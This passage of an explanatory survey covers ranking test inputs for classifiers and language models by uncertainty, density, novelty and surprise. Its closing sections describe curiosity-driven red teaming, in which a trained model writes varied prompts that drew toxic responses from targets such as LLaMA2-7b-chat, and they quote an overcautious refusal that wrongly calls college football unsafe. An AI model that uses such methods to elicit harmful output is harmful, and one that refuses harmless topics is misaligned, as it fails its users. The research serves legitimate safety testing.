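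All four scores share a weakness because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw scores. With two classes, raw scores of 20 and 10 give the first class a probability of 99.995%, and so do raw scores of −10 and −20. An input with the second pair of scores may match neither class, but it matches the first less badly, so the model appears almost certain.

### Ambiguity and atypicality

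Density and output uncertainty can rank inputs in opposite orders. If the training data contain many sloppy 4s and 9s, a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is familiar, so its density-based surprise score will be low, but output uncertainty will be high. An input unlike any digit will have a high density-based score, but output uncertainty may be low because softmax can still assign most of the probability to one class.

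Li and colleagues' method, DuFP, scores ambiguity and atypicality separately, then combines the scores. It uses nearest neighbours to estimate how dense each class's training data are around the new input's trace. Atypicality is 1 divided by the density of the predicted class. Ambiguity is the estimated probability of the most probable other class divided by that of the predicted class.

The ambiguity score separates the two inputs from the earlier DSA example, (3,0) and (0,3), which DSA could not tell apart. Both are 3 away from their predicted class, so they have the same atypicality, but their distances from the rival class are 1 and 5. In two dimensions, density falls with the square of distance, so their ambiguity scores are (3/1)² = 9 and (3/5)² = 0.36. (This leaves out a rescaling of the traces that DuFP performs first.)

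Ambiguity compares the predicted class with a rival, while atypicality considers only the predicted class. This distinction doesn't depend on whether a score uses the model's outputs or its internal activations, since DuFP computes both scores from activation traces.

To combine the scores, Li and colleagues take the logarithm of each, rescale each to run from 0 to 1 across the pool, and average them with a weight of 80% for ambiguity and 20% for atypicality. They chose the weights using training images they had set aside. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the same procedure gave atypicality a weight of only 1%. Performance was generally best with a mixture of the two, so atypicality helped, but ambiguity provided most of the useful information.

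### How distance and uncertainty compare

Li and colleagues tested DuFP on four image datasets and two text datasets. The text models were BERT networks (small language models) that sorted news stories and encyclopedia entries into fixed categories. Each dataset had a pool of normal inputs, a pool of inputs with realistic corruptions, and a pool that was half normal and half adversarial.

They measured the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which is higher when failures come earlier in the ranking. A random order scores about 50. If a share p of the inputs fails, a perfect order scores 100 × (1 − p/2), because the failures cannot all be in first place. The network got 19.7% of the normal CIFAR-10 images wrong, so the maximum for those images is about 90. Entropy scored 77.8 on them, equivalent to a ROC-AUC of about 0.85.

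The surprise scores did badly, with an APFD between 49 and 61 across all the pools. But Li and colleagues converted the scores to surprise coverage and repeatedly picked the input that added the most coverage, instead of ranking inputs by surprise itself. Each input falls into one bucket, so this procedure takes one input from every occupied bucket before it takes a second from any. Some of the first picks are therefore among the most familiar inputs in the pool. An APFD near 50 is to be expected from this procedure, and it is weak evidence against taking the inputs with the highest surprise.

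The comparison between entropy and DuFP is more informative:

| Dataset | Entropy, normal | DuFP, normal | Entropy, half adversarial | DuFP, half adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.9 | 87.5 | 52.0 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 50.8 | 55.6 |
| SVHN | 88.7 | 90.9 | 50.3 | 65.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | 86.2 | 87.4 | 83.6 | 85.1 |
| AGNews (text) | 85.1 | 86.3 | 75.8 | 76.5 |
| DBPedia (text) | 90.6 | 95.6 | 82.6 | 84.7 |

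On normal inputs, DuFP gained only 1 to 5 points over entropy. On the adversarial pools for the three small-image datasets, entropy was barely better than a random order, and DuFP gained 5 to 16 points. Unfamiliarity should help there, since the attacks can make a network confidently wrong. However, DuFP's ambiguity score also uses activation traces, so the gain may not come from atypicality alone. A simple count of activated units beat DuFP on the adversarial SVHN pool, scoring 69.4, perhaps because the attacks activate units that normal images rarely do.

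Entropy may have done well on the adversarial ImageNet-100 pool partly because the attacks were weak. Half of the pool was adversarial, but DuFP's score of 85.1 is possible only if the network failed on at most 30% of the pool, so it must have classified at least some of the altered images correctly.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues ran a comparison that does select the inputs with the highest surprise scores first. They studied 68 image classifiers that they had fine-tuned, each by training an existing network further on a smaller set of new images. Both the new images and the test images had a particular corruption, such as noise or altered brightness. The researchers' own method, MetaSel, learns to predict mistakes partly from the differences between a network's outputs before and after fine-tuning.

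They measured each method by the number of failures it selected, divided by the most it could have selected within the budget. MetaSel did best or tied for best in all 92 combinations of model and budget that they examined in detail, where the budgets were between 1% and 10% of the pool. The runner-up is more relevant here:

- A method that combines output uncertainty with disagreement among several extra networks came second 43 times.
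- DATIS, which uses the labels of nearby training images to compare the predicted class with its closest rival, came second 27 times.
- A method that averages the output probabilities of similar test inputs came second 15 times.
- Plain uncertainty scores came second six times, and another trained predictor once.

LSA, DSA and MDSA never came second, though DSA was the best of the three. DATIS shows that distances between traces can be useful when they measure ambiguity. MetaSel's features also include two scores for how unfamiliar an input is, one for the network before fine-tuning and one for after, and the paper reports that every feature helped.

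This experiment was unlikely to favour selection by distance alone, because the developers had already fine-tuned each network on images with the same corruption as the test images, so the test images were no longer very unfamiliar. The results suggest that distance is a poor choice once a model has adapted to its new setting, but they are less informative about pools that contain inputs unlike any the model was trained on.

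Distance scores also take longer to compute than uncertainty scores. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues took 228 seconds to rank the CIFAR-100 pool with DSA and 27 with DeepGini. Li and colleagues needed almost ten hours for a version of DSA on SVHN, but less than a tenth of a second for any of the plain uncertainty scores.

### Which failures are worth finding

All these comparisons count every misclassified input equally, but a tester may care far more about some failures than others, depending on the application. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (Song, Borg and colleagues, 2022) describes a collaboration with Axis Communications, which develops software for counting people in video from places such as shopping malls. If the software misses one person in an odd hat, the daily total hardly changes, so the developers largely ignore rare cases. In a security camera, missing an intruder who crawls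 under the lens would be a serious failure, so an unusual image that isn't worth labelling for people counting may be worth labelling for security.

Surprise adequacy was not relevant to the people-counting team. Another team at Axis compared it with several other measures for deciding what additional data to collect. That team chose a measure proposed by Pleiss and colleagues, partly because surprise adequacy did not scale to its data. Axis works with between 100,000 and 10 million images, at much higher resolution than the research datasets. DSA compares each new trace with every stored one, so 10 million training images would require about 170 times as many comparisons per input as the 60,000 in MNIST. Song and colleagues don't report how the measures performed, so the team's choice shows that surprise adequacy was hard to use at this scale but doesn't show that it picked the wrong images.

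Some failures on very unfamiliar inputs may not matter. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues left out the strongest corruptions because even people struggle to recognise the images. A distance score could well rank such images first. Uncertainty scores have a similar problem. Byun and colleagues note that a model can be uncertain because it lacked relevant training data or because the input is noisy. More training data won't help a model read an illegible digit.

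One way to test whether the selected inputs are useful is to train on them. Byun and colleagues added 600 EMNIST images to the training data of each of their four networks, choosing them at random, by output entropy or by DSA:

| Network | Random | Entropy | DSA, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97.5% | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| B | 95.7% | 96.8% | 97.4% |
| C | 95.0% | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| D | 90.6% | 89.9% | 91.9% |

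Retraining on inputs chosen by DSA gave higher accuracy than retraining on those chosen by entropy for all four networks, although the two had been equally good at finding failures. This is some evidence that unfamiliar inputs are especially useful for repair when the new data differ from the old. But the researchers retrained too few times for a statistical test, and most of the differences are small. By contrast, Ma and colleagues found that on data from the same source as the training set, their best uncertainty scores gave larger gains in accuracy than surprise adequacy or random choice.

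Output uncertainty is the better first choice for a classifier whose test pool resembles its training data, since it usually finds more failures and takes almost no computation. Distance is worth adding when the pool may contain adversarial images or data from a new source, preferably as a supplement to uncertainty. This advice applies only to models that choose from a fixed list of classes. Li and colleagues point out that DuFP does not work for models that predict a quantity or generate text, because they have no predicted class whose density it could estimate.

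## Measuring unfamiliarity when a language model's training data cannot be used

Surprise adequacy requires training data, and DSA also requires that data to be divided into classes. Chatbot testers usually have neither the data nor the classes. Developers train language models on vast, mixed collections of text that they often keep secret. Without classes, LSA and MDSA can only compare a new prompt with all the training data at once.

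Having the training corpus would not help much. Yoon and colleagues, who developed *Clotho*, point out that what matters in practice is how well the model does a specific task, which the developer describes in a fixed prompt template. In the shop example, the template would contain the returns policy, and only the customer's message would change. The message's similarity to text on the internet is probably a poor guide to whether the model will apply the policy correctly.

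Yoon and colleagues ran inputs from eight tasks through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. The average cosine distance was 0.03 within a task and 1.13 between tasks. Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. In a pool of mixed tasks, a distance score would therefore mostly reflect which task an input came from rather than how hard it was.

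Within a single task, failing inputs tended to lie outside the densest region of passing ones. To check whether this pattern depends on the task, the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They computed these directions from passing inputs of either the same task or a different one. They then measured the gap between passing and failing inputs relative to the spread within each group. For spelling correction, this ratio was 0.74 with directions from the same task and 0.31 with directions from news classification. Using directions from a different task also lowered the ratio for adding up the odd numbers in a list (from 0.59 to 0.25) and for repairing JSON, a data format (from 0.10 to 0.015). A tester therefore needs a separate reference set for each task.

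### Fitting a density to passing inputs

*Clotho* builds its reference set from inputs that the model answers correctly:

1. The tester writes about ten inputs that the model mostly gets right.
2. The tester records the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, and uses PCA to reduce it to about ten numbers.
3. A program fits a Gaussian mixture to these points. This is a density made up of several bell curves, each with its own centre, width and weight.
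4. The tester chooses ten more inputs, runs them and labels the responses. The inputs that pass join the others in step 3, and the program fits the mixture again. This continues until the labelling budget runs out.
5. Each remaining input gets the score −ln p, where p is the density of the mixture at its hidden state.

The score is LSA with a different reference set and density estimator. A mixture is a compromise between LSA, which places a bell curve on every stored trace, and MDSA, which uses a single mean. It can handle the earlier example on which MDSA failed, with clusters around −5 and 5. Suppose the clusters are equally large and each has a standard deviation of 1. A new input at 5 then has a density of 0.5 × 0.399 = 0.199 and a score of 1.6. An input at 0, halfway between the clusters, scores 13.4.

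The researchers ran every input ten times and counted it as passing if more than five responses were correct. Labelling 500 inputs this way means checking up to 5,000 responses by hand, unless a program can check them against an answer key.

The program also adjusts the number of bell curves and dimensions as labels come in, but it keeps the layer fixed. Taking hidden states from a layer halfway through the network lowered the correlation between the score and the pass rate by 12.5% on average, and taking them from a layer a third of the way through lowered it by 38.8%.

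### Choosing which inputs to label

*Clotho* fills half of each batch with inputs that could belong to more than one of the bell curves, as measured by entropy. It fills the other half with inputs as far as possible from everything already in the reference set or the batch, as adaptive random testing does.

In the two-cluster example, an input at 0 is equally likely to belong to either cluster, so its entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two clusters. An input at 20 is far from both clusters, but it is so much closer to the cluster at 5 that its entropy is almost zero. The entropy rule would pick the input at 0 and ignore the one at 20, while the distance rule would pick the one at 20 first.

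Entropy here reflects uncertainty about which cluster an input belongs to, not about whether it will pass. Both clusters consist of passing inputs, so an input between them may or may not pass. Distance seems to provide most of the benefit. Compared with labelling inputs at random, the combined rule raised the correlation with pass rates by 16% on average, but it was only 2.5% better than distance alone. For Mistral 7B, which failed more often than the other two models, distance alone did about 10% better than the combined rule.

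### Distance from success

*Clotho* builds its reference set from inputs the model gets right, whereas the original method used the network's training data. The score therefore requires labels and no longer measures how much an input differs from the training data. An input that closely resembles the training text can still score high if the model fails on the inputs around it. The older scores are low for inputs on which the training data taught the network a wrong answer. *Clotho* avoids this weakness because a tester who checks the responses will not add such inputs to the reference set.

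But a high score now means only that an input is unlike the successes found so far. If the model handles a group of inputs well but the tester has not yet labelled any of them, the whole group will score as likely failures.

The method can also miss failures that closely resemble successes. Suppose the shop's model correctly accepts the return of a kettle bought 10 days ago but wrongly refuses one bought 29 days ago. If the two prompts have nearly the same hidden state, the second will get a low score because the first is in the reference set.

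The mixture is also fitted only to passing inputs. Failing inputs help to set the number of dimensions but are otherwise unused. Mistral passed only 8% of the inputs in the odd-number task, so labelling 500 randomly chosen inputs would have supplied about 40 points for fitting the mixture. A classifier trained on both passes and failures would use all 500 labels, but Yoon and colleagues did not include one among their baselines.

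### How well *Clotho* finds failures

Yoon and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on eight tasks with 6,000 to 20,518 inputs each. MDSA, fitted to a random reference set, had an average ROC-AUC of 0.655. *Clotho* averaged 0.716, using 500 inputs per task that the researchers had labelled (on average, 5.4% of a task's inputs). Its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.57 for tagging parts of speech with Mistral to 0.91 for finding syntax errors with Gemma.

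The following table shows how many of the 100 highest-scoring inputs failed on Llama, averaged over ten runs:

| Task | *Clotho* | MDSA | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the odd numbers in a list | 95.9 | 29.0 | 38.1 |
| Fix typos from GitHub | 95.7 | 82.4 | 48.4 |
| Repair JSON | 92.3 | 89.8 | 24.9 |
| Find model names in abstracts | 69.7 | 39.0 | 44.0 |
| Tag parts of speech | 64.3 | 74.6 | 25.1 |
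| Correct spelling | 75.3 | 69.2 | 18.3 |
| Find syntax errors in Python | 84.8 | 76.7 | 60.6 |
| Classify news topics | 52.0 | 64.9 | 20.2 |

Across all three models, about 80 of *Clotho*'s top 100 inputs failed, compared with 73 for MDSA and 39 in a random order. MDSA, a much simpler score, therefore achieved most of the gain over random choice. *Clotho*'s mixture helped most where the inputs formed scattered clusters, as in the odd-number task, where MDSA did worse than random choice on Llama.

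A tester may not need all 500 labels. The correlation between *Clotho*'s score and the pass rate, averaged over the tasks and models, was 0.33 after 100 labels and 0.37 after 500.

Scores based on the model's output often did better. The best one measured how much the hidden state at the end of the answer varied across ten answers to the same prompt. It had the highest correlation with the pass rate on six of the eight tasks for Llama and on five for Mistral. But generating the answers took several days, while reading the hidden states of the prompts took a few minutes. *Clotho* also found failures that the output-based scores missed. For Gemma on the syntax-error task, its correlation was 0.70, while no output-based score exceeded 0.09. This may be because a model can repeat the same wrong answer ten times, which leaves no disagreement to measure.

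All eight tasks use fairly simple prompts and have clear right answers. Yoon and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for qualities such as tone, for reasoning models, or for agents, which act over many steps and can fail at any of them. The ranking also isn't designed to find different kinds of failure, so the top inputs may all fail in the same way.

### Applying the ranking to closed models

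Yoon and colleagues could not access the hidden states of proprietary models, so they ran the whole procedure, including the labelling, on an open model and applied the resulting ranking to Claude Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They found 42.5 failures in the top 100 tests, compared with 18.7 in a random 100.

Success depended heavily on the task. For spelling correction, Claude Haiku failed 187 of the top 500 inputs in Gemma's ranking, compared with 59 of a random 500. For JSON repair, Mistral's ranking had a correlation of 0.57 with Mistral's own pass rates but −0.01 with those of GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini failed only 8 of the top 500 inputs in that ranking, fewer than the 15 expected by chance. Mistral failed about 69% of the JSON inputs and GPT-4o mini about 3%, so the two probably failed for different reasons. A small open model may be equally poor at predicting failures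 in the strongest closed models, which rarely fail tasks this simple.

The successful transfers suggest that some inputs are hard for most models. If the score reflected how unfamiliar an input was to one particular model, there would be little reason to expect it to predict the failures of another company's model, unless the two had trained on similar text.

The difficulty of a question may be visible in its text, without using the model's hidden states. *HARISSA* (2026) compared two classifiers that predicted whether a language model would answer correctly, before it had generated anything. One, known as a probe, was trained on the model's hidden states, and the other read only the question. On BBH, a set of reasoning problems, the probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.81 and the text classifier 0.74. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, the figures were 0.63 and 0.53. The paper's explanation is that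 the difficulty of BBH problems is visible in the question, whereas answering the medical questions depends on whether the model knows a particular fact.

The probe in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also had access to the first 48 tokens of the answer. It reached 0.758 on 412 answers, 45 of them wrong, while a classifier based on word frequencies in the same text reached 0.641. A fine-tuned language model was a stronger text-based classifier, and the paper concludes that hidden states do not outperform every such classifier when comparing different questions.

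*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model would solve a programming problem. To keep its probe from relying on length, the study subtracted the part that length could explain linearly from each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state.

The *Clotho* experiments had no such correction and no baseline that used only the text, so length or other visible features may explain some of the score's success. The ranking would still be just as useful for finding failures, but a tester might get a similar one without access to hidden states.

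*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) used a separate language model to select test tasks for AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. The model read each task and rated its difficulty from 1 to 4. In one test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, an agent based on GPT 5.2 Codex failed 53.0% of the 100 tasks selected by difficulty and 27.4% of those selected at random. This method needs no labels from the agent and no distance measurements, so it is a strong baseline for any unfamiliarity score intended for closed models.

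### Surprise adequacy on code classifiers

Some language models meet the requirements of the original method. For a model fine-tuned to sort code into categories, the categories are the classes, and the fine-tuning data can serve as the reference set even if the original corpus was large and secret.

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) studied 17 such models on three tasks: recognising whether two pieces of code do the same thing (clone detection), finding security vulnerabilities, and identifying technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make code harder to maintain. It compared LSA, DSA and MDSA with four scores based on the models' output probabilities: confidence, margin, entropy and DeepGini.

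They combined each score with 12 sampling rules. For finding failures, the best-ranked rule overall was DeepEST, an adaptive method. With DeepEST and a budget of 200 inputs, the median numbers of failures were:

| Task | Confidence | Margin | DSA | LSA | MDSA | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 76 | 77 | 88 | 63 | 73 | 41 |
| Technical debt | 102 | 102 | 119 | 106 | 108 | 80 |
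| Vulnerabilities | 95 | 95 | 75 | 77 | 71 | 77 |

Across all tasks, models, rules and budgets, margin and confidence ranked best, and DSA was also competitive. DSA found the most failures in two of the three tasks shown here, but it did no better than random selection on the vulnerability task. Its clone detection results varied far more than those of confidence, and that task included only three models.

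DSA may have done better than LSA and MDSA because Asgari and colleagues appear to use the same variant of it as Ma and colleagues. This variant measures the distance from the new input to another class, so it partly captures ambiguity.

The sampling rules are also designed to allow an estimate of the model's accuracy. Many draw inputs at random with odds that depend on the score, and none simply takes the highest-scoring inputs. The failure counts therefore depend on the spread of the scores as well as their order, and they don't show what a tester would find by testing the highest-scoring inputs first.

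LSA and MDSA were the best scores for estimating accuracy. The most accurate sampling rule, KCenterHT, divides the pool into groups with similar scores and samples at random within each. Compared with random sampling, KCenterHT with LSA reduced the typical error from 2.5 to 2.0 percentage points for clone detection, from 3.4 to 2.5 for technical debt and from 3.4 to 3.0 for vulnerabilities. Random sampling would need roughly 85% more labels to match the technical debt result, because its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

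Neuron coverage, the older measure that counts activated units, has also been a poor guide to failures in language models. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on five models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise. The researchers concluded that most of the extra coverage came from the inputs being new, rather than from the errors.

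### The probability of the prompt

A language model can also provide a familiarity score without a reference set. During training it learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, so it should give higher probabilities to text that resembles its training data. To score a prompt, a tester averages −ln p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the average is (0.69 + 2.30 + 3.91) / 3 = 2.30 nats. Researchers often report this as perplexity, which is e raised to the average, or 10 in this example.

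The score needs no labels, but it predicted failures poorly when Yoon and colleagues tested it. On six of their eight tasks, the correlation between a prompt's average log-probability and its pass rate was between −0.11 and 0.15. On the other two, adding odd numbers and finding model names in abstracts, it was between −0.19 and −0.43, so the models tended to do worse on prompts to which they assigned higher probability. For Mistral on the odd-number task, reversing the score would have given a correlation of 0.43, the same as *Clotho* achieved with 500 labels, but a tester would need labels to know to reverse it.

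Length could explain the reversal. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) found that the perplexity of well-written Wikipedia sentences fell as they got longer, and varied widely among sentences of fewer than 25 tokens. A longer list of numbers may likewise have a lower average surprise per token, even though it gives the model more numbers to add.

Averaging can also hide an unusual passage. Suppose a customer's message has 10 tokens with an average surprise of 4 nats. If the customer adds 30 predictable tokens with an average of 1 nat, the score falls to (40 + 30) / 40 = 1.75 nats, although the unusual passage is still there. Using the total instead would make long messages seem less familiar, because even these predictable tokens raise it from 40 to 70 nats.

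Vocabulary also affects perplexity. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the two generated texts with the lowest perplexity were a repetitive one and one with very simple words and sentences. A well-formed text that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest perplexity. A tester who ranked prompts by perplexity might therefore select those with odd words, whether or not the task was hard.

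One partial remedy is to score only the words that carry the relevant information. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) measured a model's familiarity with factual statements by averaging the probabilities of the tokens that name the object of each statement. An average over all tokens would mostly reflect common function words and the structure of the prompt. A tester who uses a fixed template could leave out the template's tokens, though the length of the text that fills it would still affect the score.

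Probability can mislead even when the only question is whether a text comes from a new source. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) tested this with the perplexity of a model's output instead of its prompt. A model trained to summarise articles from one news collection, XSum, had lower perplexity on articles from another, CNN/DailyMail, than on XSum itself. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) cites 2019 work in which image models also gave higher probabilities to some images from outside their training distribution.

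The rarity of an input may also have only a limited effect on accuracy. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) hypothesised that a rare input would lower accuracy only when handling it depends on experience with that specific input, because models can often generalise to inputs they have not seen. The paper predicted that the probability of the output would affect accuracy in more cases, since a model can fall back on probable outputs whenever it is uncertain of the answer.

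Comparing paraphrases would separate the effect of unfamiliar wording from that of a difficult question. *Adam's Law* (2026) proposes that when prompts have the same meaning, language models do better on those with more common wording. If that holds for the shop's model, a tester could ask the kettle question in both common and rare wording and check whether the answer changes. The effect would not justify ranking different questions by their probability, because an easy question in rare wording could still be easier than a hard one in common wording.

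## Novelty against earlier tests, and deviation from a prediction

The scores described so far compare an input with a body of data, such as a training set or a list of inputs the model handles well. A tester can also measure an input's novelty by comparing it with the tests already run, or compare the model's response with a prediction. These two comparisons can give opposite results and lead to different ways of searching for failures, though researchers often treat them as one.

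### Memory and prediction

*Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) reviewed mathematical models of novelty and surprise. Detecting novelty requires a memory, since an item is novel if nothing in memory is close enough to it. Surprise requires a predictor, and it arises when an event differs from the prediction, even if the event is familiar. For example, a driver who has just pressed the unlock button is surprised to find the car door locked, despite having encountered many locked doors before.

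Suppose a tester has sent the shop's model 40 refund requests, all in English and all within 30 days of purchase, and the model accepted every one. The tester now sends the first request in Welsh. The tester knows that the model handles Welsh well, and so gives acceptance a probability of 0.95. The model accepts, so the answer's surprise score is only −ln 0.95, or about 0.05 nats, even though the request is novel.

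The tester then repeats one of the English requests word for word, and the model refuses. The repeated request has no novelty. If the tester predicts from the 41 acceptances so far, plus one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary refusal to keep either outcome from having zero probability, a refusal has a probability of 1/43 and a surprise score of 3.76 nats.

Whether the refusal is novel depends on what the tester stores. Its wording may be familiar from replies to customers who asked too late, but it has never been the reply to this request. The psychologist D. E. Berlyne called a new combination of familiar parts relatively novel. Barto and colleagues find such combinations hard to classify as novel or surprising, because one part may create an expectation about the other, and a mismatch is then a surprise.

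They also suggest that novelty may always bring some surprise, because people who constantly predict what comes next cannot have predicted something they have never met. This could apply to a support agent who opens a message and finds it in Welsh, but not to the tester, who chose the Welsh request and was predicting only the answer.

A tester who ranks inputs only by novelty would put the repeated English request last, and so would probably not notice if a model update had changed the answer.

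Barto and colleagues object to the common practice in machine learning of calling an item novel when its estimated probability is low. An event that happened once, years ago, may be improbable but still familiar. On this view, LSA and the *Clotho* score measure rarity rather than novelty. Suppose one of 1,000 stored inputs is in Welsh. A second Welsh input still lies in a region of low density, so its density-based score is high, but its novelty is low because it is close to a stored input.

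### Separating the two in human behaviour

In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) designed an experiment in which novelty and surprise would have different effects. Twelve people clicked through a network of ten images to find an eleventh, the goal. Each image had four buttons that led to other images or back to the same one, and three images were traps that were hard to leave. After each participant had reached the goal five times, the researchers swapped two images without telling them.

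Xu and colleagues defined the novelty of an image as −ln((C + 1)/(t + 11)), where C is the number of times the participant has seen it and t is the total number of images seen. They acknowledge that this measures rarity. After 100 images, one that has appeared 50 times has a novelty of −ln(51/111) = 0.78, and one that has never appeared has a novelty of −ln(1/111) = 4.71. Surprise was proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability of the next image given the current image and the chosen button. The swap put familiar images in unexpected places, so they were surprising but not novel, like the refused English request.

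On average, participants needed 118 clicks to find the goal for the first time, whereas random clicking would take about 10,000. In the first search after the swap, they needed 68. The researchers compared mathematical models of how the participants chose. In the best model, people seek novel images and learn faster after a surprise. It predicted 51% of the clicks in the first search, while models in which people seek uncertain outcomes predicted at most 46%, and guessing would predict 25%. After the swap, models with faster learning after a surprise fitted the behaviour better than models with a constant learning rate. In the best model, a highly surprising image raised the learning rate more than eightfold.

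Novelty explained how people explored, and surprise explained how they adapted to a change. By loose analogy, testers might use novelty to search for unknown failures and surprise to check a model after an update. Xu and colleagues point out that seeking uncertainty could make more sense if the task were to map the network accurately instead of finding one goal. Finding out where a model fails is arguably a mapping task of this kind.

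### Adaptive random testing

Software engineers developed adaptive random testing for ordinary programs. It assumes that failures occupy connected regions of the input space, so that the neighbours of a passing test will probably pass too. The next test should therefore be far from all the earlier ones:

1. The tester draws a random group of candidates from the pool.
2. For each candidate, a program measures the distance to every test already run and keeps the smallest.
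3. The tester runs the candidate whose smallest distance is the largest, then starts again.

Suppose candidate A is at distances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 from three earlier tests, and candidate B is at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. A is farther away on average, but it is nearly a repeat of the third test, so its score is 0.2. B scores 0.5, so the tester runs B.

Yoon and colleagues adapted this procedure to prompt templates in 2025, using 46 tasks with known answers and two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It needs only the text of the inputs, plus a way to measure distance between texts. Their most successful measure was normalised compression distance:

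NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Here C is the length of a text after compression, and xy is the two texts joined together. Compression programs save space by exploiting repetition, so two similar texts joined together compress to little more than the length of one alone. If x compresses to 100 bytes, y to 120 and the joined text to 130, the distance is 30/120 = 0.25. If the joined text compresses to 210 bytes, the distance is 110/120 = 0.92.

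With this distance, the average percentage of faults detected (APFD) was 53.5 across the 46 tasks, compared with 49.9 for random order, which the researchers report as an average improvement of 7.24%. The outputs from the selected tests also contained 9.5% more distinct words than those from random tests. Measuring distance only to tests that had passed raised the APFD by another 0.96% on average.

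The average conceals large differences between tasks:

| Task | Compression distance | Distance in meaning | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out a position from directions | 82.6 | 48.7 | 48.3 |
| Count objects in a description | 60.3 | 26.1 | 50.6 |
| Classify encyclopedia entries | 51.9 | 66.6 | 50.1 |
| Reason about coloured objects | 40.1 | 34.5 | 48.6 |

The second column uses Sentence-BERT, a model that represents a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Compression distance did worse than random order on 17 of the 46 tasks, and distance in meaning gave no statistically significant improvement overall. Yoon and colleagues suggest that some tasks depend on the form of a text and others on its meaning. They propose predicting the best measure for each task, but leave that to future research.

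Novelty therefore helps only if the distance between inputs matches differences in the model's behaviour. Like the *Clotho* score, adaptive random testing can miss a failing input that closely resembles a passing one, such as a refund request that differs only in the number of days. It can also use tests on differences that don't matter. Replacing "kettle" with "dehumidifier" changes the text more than replacing 29 days with 31, although the same returns policy applies to both products.

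### Curiosity-driven red teaming

Adaptive random testing chooses inputs from an existing pool, but red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, often requires new prompts. A second language model, the red-team model, can write them. Developers can train it by reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. If the reward depends only on how bad the target model's responses are, the red-team model tends to find a few successful prompts and repeat them.

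Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, added rewards for novelty. The full reward for a prompt x that draws a response y is:

R(y) − β·KL − λ₀ ln π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x)

- **R(y)** is the probability, according to an automated classifier, that the response is toxic.
- **KL** measures how far the red-team model has drifted from the language model it started as. Subtracting it discourages gibberish.
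- **−ln π(x)** is the Shannon surprise of the prompt for the red-team model that wrote it. Its average is the entropy, so this term rewards randomness.
- **B₁(x)** falls as the prompt shares more short word sequences with earlier prompts.
- **B₂(x)** falls as the prompt's embedding becomes more similar to those of earlier prompts.

The weights β, λ₀, λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each term. B₁ measures repeated wording and B₂ measures repeated meaning. "Can I return the kettle" shares three of its four two-word sequences with "Can I return the toaster", so B₁ would lower its score. "Is it possible to send my kettle back" shares none with the toaster question, but B₂ would still lower its score because the meaning is similar.

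Randomness alone does not produce novelty, because it takes no account of earlier tests. A red-team model that picks evenly among 20 stock prompts has an entropy of ln 20, or 3.0 nats, even after it has used all 20 and can produce nothing new. When Hong and colleagues added only the entropy term, the variety of word sequences did not improve. Adding B₁ increased variety in both wording and meaning, and using all three terms together produced the most variety.

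The red-team model was a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, which was very small for 2024. When the target was another copy of GPT-2 that continued film reviews, the novelty rewards made the prompts more varied, but the share of toxic responses stayed about the same. When the targets were two models trained to follow instructions, the novelty rewards increased both the variety of the prompts and the share of toxic responses. The researchers think exploration helped more in this case because the task was harder.

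Some gain in variety was to be expected, because the training rewarded low overlap in wording and distance in meaning, and the researchers measured variety by the same two properties. The gain also doesn't show how many different failure modes the prompts revealed.

Hong and colleagues then tested LLaMA2-7b-chat, which its developers had trained to avoid toxic responses. An earlier evaluation with a fixed set of prompts had found a toxicity rate of 0%, but the red-team model found 196 prompts whose responses the classifier marked as toxic. Some of these responses may be a different kind of failure. One published example, which the classifier gave a 51% probability of being toxic, is a polite refusal that wrongly describes college football as unreal and unsafe. Most readers would probably call it false rather than toxic.

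### Trading failures for variety

Simpler ways of increasing variety worked less well than the novelty rewards. Raising the KL weight β kept the red-team model closer to ordinary text, which made its prompts more varied but less effective. Hong and colleagues found no value of β that matched the novelty rewards on both variety and effectiveness. Making the model choose its words more randomly also increased variety, but by less than the novelty rewards did.

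Another method rewarded variety in the target's responses instead of in the prompts. Its prompts were less varied. Hong and colleagues point out that prompts can produce varied responses even if the red-team model has already used them many times.

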